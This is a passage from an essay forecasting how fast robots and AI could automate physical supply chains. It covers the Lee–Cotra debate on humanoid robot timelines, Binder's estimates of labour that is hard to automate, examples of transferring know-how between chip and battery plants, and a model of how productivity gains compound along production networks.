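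Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable ones. Raising yearly output from about 54,000, the likely total for 2026, to 100 million in that time would take 11 doublings, or one every 11 to 22 months, which is not especially slow for a new industry. Most of his 50-year median must therefore come from the wait for a good enough robot and the work that remains after production has scaled up.

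**Profit incentives.** Lee questions whether replacing a chip plant's staff with robots would increase output much. If it didn't, the owner would save only their wages. The Samsung engineer's account supports this doubt, since advanced plants already process wafers automatically and need people mainly for maintenance and repair. The engineer thinks reliable humanoids might raise output by less than 1 per cent. Cotra answers that building more plants would bring the larger reward, because chip supply already limits AI companies. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable but suspects the real difficulty is moving expert knowledge to a new site.

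The interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that firms might have much less reason to automate the many small suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this problem, much as language models learned many kinds of writing at once. If one such robot could take over 390 of the 400 processes in the illustration, only ten would need separate projects, and teams would finish all ten in 2.9 years on average, not counting the time needed to develop the robot.

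Both would watch the number of humanoid robots and how well they work. Cotra wants to track improvements in robot hands and find out whether a great hand can't yet be built or just wouldn't be profitable. If general-purpose robotics makes no progress over the next few years, she would lengthen her forecast. She also proposes mapping every step in producing AI systems, counting the people they depend on, and watching whether that number falls. She guesses it is tens of millions today.

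Lee would especially watch the cost of humanoids and how easily owners can repair them. If their numbers rose rapidly, he would think he was probably wrong, even if their hands were clumsy, because factories could fit machines with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but firms bought few humanoids, he would conclude that specialised machines still needed people beside them. Cotra would count those specialised machines as progress too. Humanoid sales are rising fast, but so few of the robots do productive work that the sales do not yet show whether Lee is wrong.

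### How much work is hard to automate

Binder answers many of these doubts in *The AI industrial explosion part 5*. He uses O*NET, a US database of the tasks in each occupation, to classify the work a machine-building economy would need. The table divides his 33 per cent for manual work among factories, outdoor work and maintenance, using his figures for each.

| Kind of work | Approximate share of labour |
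|---|---|
| No longer necessary, or possible from a distance | 53% |
| Operating vehicles and other machines | 6% |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% |
| Manual work in factories | 16% |
| Manual work outdoors | 11% |
| Maintenance and repair | 6% |

He thinks an AI that could do remote office work could also learn to control most machines, as people do within hours or months. He guesses that if engineers had to automate everything today, with AGI available, they would fail at a few per cent of tasks. The hardest would be routing floppy cables and working by feel in places the robot cannot see, such as plugging in connectors inside a cabinet. He expects engineers to solve most of the remaining problems during the several years it would take to build enough robots anyway.

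These shares measure working time, which is a poor guide to the number of engineering projects needed. Automating similar reports at thousands of plants might take one project, while automating repairs to a hundred different machines might take a hundred. Maintenance, at 6 per cent of working time, could therefore require a large part of the engineering. Binder also says he has not graded construction tasks one by one, so his confidence about them rests on general judgement.

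### Copying, simulating and avoiding the hard steps

AI has an advantage that Lee's thought experiment leaves out. Once one system has learned a job, its owner can copy it to every machine that does the same job. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC provides some evidence of how much copied know-how can help, though the company moved the knowledge between human organisations. Its first Arizona plant began making test wafers in April 2024, according to Silicon UK's *TSMC Arizona Chip Plant Yields 4 Percent Higher Than Taiwan*. By the last quarter of that year, the plant was in volume production with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's Arizona Fab 21 mass produces 4nm chips*.

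That took six to eight months, much less than Intel needed for a new process. But Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) reports that the project had a rocky start because TSMC could not find enough skilled people to install the equipment. This supports Cotra's view that automating such work would be valuable. It also supports part of Lee's concern, because TSMC had trouble setting up the plant even though it already knew how to make the chips.

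Battery makers also transfer know-how. *Ford Starts U.S. Battery Production With CATL Technology* (RTTNews, 2026) reports that Ford has begun making cells in Michigan with technology licensed from the Chinese company CATL, but plans to increase production only in 2027. An immigration raid in 2025 delayed production at another Georgia battery plant when officials detained Korean workers who were helping to start it up. AI could provide such knowledge without workers having to travel. The software could be copied instantly, but each copy would have to adjust to differences between machines, and rival firms might refuse to share what their systems had learned.

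Simulation would help most where engineers already understand the physics. The Samsung engineer explains that in chipmaking, a change at step 50 can cause defects at step 350, and some faults appear only when a plant processes a thousand wafers a day. AI cannot simulate a fault if nobody knows its cause. It could learn more from each production run and so need fewer runs, but the engineer doubts that it could do without them.

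Robots have a similar problem with training data. Language models learned from vast amounts of text, but nobody has a comparable record of physical work. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* describes how Google set up a room of robot arms to practise tasks around the clock and later closed it. Developers also collect examples from people controlling robots remotely, or train robots in simulation, though simulations still handle fine movements poorly. A reader of Binder's post suggests that AI could improve the simulators well before it matches people at everything, because improving them mainly requires programming and physics.

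Another reader, commenting on the magazine's article, questions whether the data shortage would last. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control in hours, so an AI that learned as well as people do should not need millions of examples. Recent progress partly supports this. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of manipulation tasks that he judged beyond current robots, and the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them within a few months. His later, harder set remains unsolved. Demonstrations do not measure reliability, but they suggest that robots' skills can improve quickly.

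Even with better data, hardware would still limit what robots can do. Inference Magazine describes a British research programme that is developing sensitive artificial skin and new kinds of robot muscle. AI could suggest materials and layouts, but engineers would need to test whether a skin survives a month of heavy use. Simulation can reduce the number of prototypes they test, though the magazine expects that some testing will still be necessary.

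Engineers can sometimes avoid such problems by changing the product. Binder's examples include cable channels that a machine can reach, parts that line up on pins, and equipment with modules that a robot can swap out when faulty and repair elsewhere. Engineers can also bolt a welding torch to a robot's arm, so the robot doesn't need fingers to hold it. Binder also points out that people with simple hook prostheses farm, weld and work in construction. In the 400-process illustration, redesign that removed the need for the slowest 20 processes would shorten the project from 6.6 years to 3.

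But every substitute needs its own testing. When the Korean company LG Energy Solution switched a Michigan plant to another battery chemistry, it had to install and validate new equipment, its North American head explains in *Inside The $2 Billion Battery Factory Making Cells For Tesla And Toyota* (Kothari). A substitute can also be harder to use. Ola chose a dry coating method for its cells partly because it needs less expensive equipment, but Mint reports that the method is much more difficult to master. Redesign is easiest in a new factory, where engineers can choose machines that suit one another. Old mines and power stations would keep some jobs that are awkward to automate until their owners rebuilt the sites.

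### Improvements that accumulate along the chain

Long supply chains take more work to automate, but they also spread the benefits of each improvement. If a mine produces cheaper ore, the steelworks can make cheaper steel, and so on to the finished robot. McNerney, Savoie and colleagues (2018), in *How production networks amplify economic growth*, write this as

fall in price = own improvement + average fall in the price of inputs,

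where each input counts in proportion to its share of the industry's costs.

Suppose every industry becomes 1 per cent more productive each year, and goods from other industries make up 60 per cent of its costs. The price of its product falls by 1 per cent a year because of its own improvement, 0.6 per cent because of its suppliers' improvement, 0.36 per cent because of their suppliers' improvement, and so on, for a total of 2.5 per cent. If such goods made up only 20 per cent of costs, the total would be 1.25 per cent.

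The data fit this pattern reasonably well. Across 1,400 industries in 40 countries between 1995 and 2009, an industry's own improvements lowered its price by an average of 1.06 per cent a year, while cheaper inputs lowered it by 1.65 per cent. Cheaper inputs accounted for more than half of the price fall in 64 per cent of industries. Industries with longer supply chains in 1995 tended to have faster price falls afterwards, even compared with the same industry in other countries. McNerney and colleagues note that this does not strictly prove that longer chains caused the faster falls. Industries with long chains also tended to make faster improvements of their own.

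They measure prices relative to wages. In their model, which ignores profits, this makes the price of a product equal to all the human work that goes into it, from the mine onwards. The two averages therefore imply that this work fell by about 2.7 per cent a year. If that continued, the remaining-labour limit would double every 26 years. The work in Chinese electrical and optical equipment fell by about 10 per cent a year, which would double the limit every seven years. Hypergrowth under such a limit would require the work to fall by at least 35 per cent a year. In the example with 60 per cent inputs, that would take improvements of 14 per cent a year in every industry.

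AI might achieve that for a time by removing most of the human work at many stages at once. A product's price depends on the average improvement along its chain, so it can fall sharply even while people still do a few jobs that are hard to automate. The chain is fully automated only when the slowest project is finished. In the 400-process illustration, 95 per cent of the processes run without people after three years, but the last one takes another 3.6 years on average to automate.
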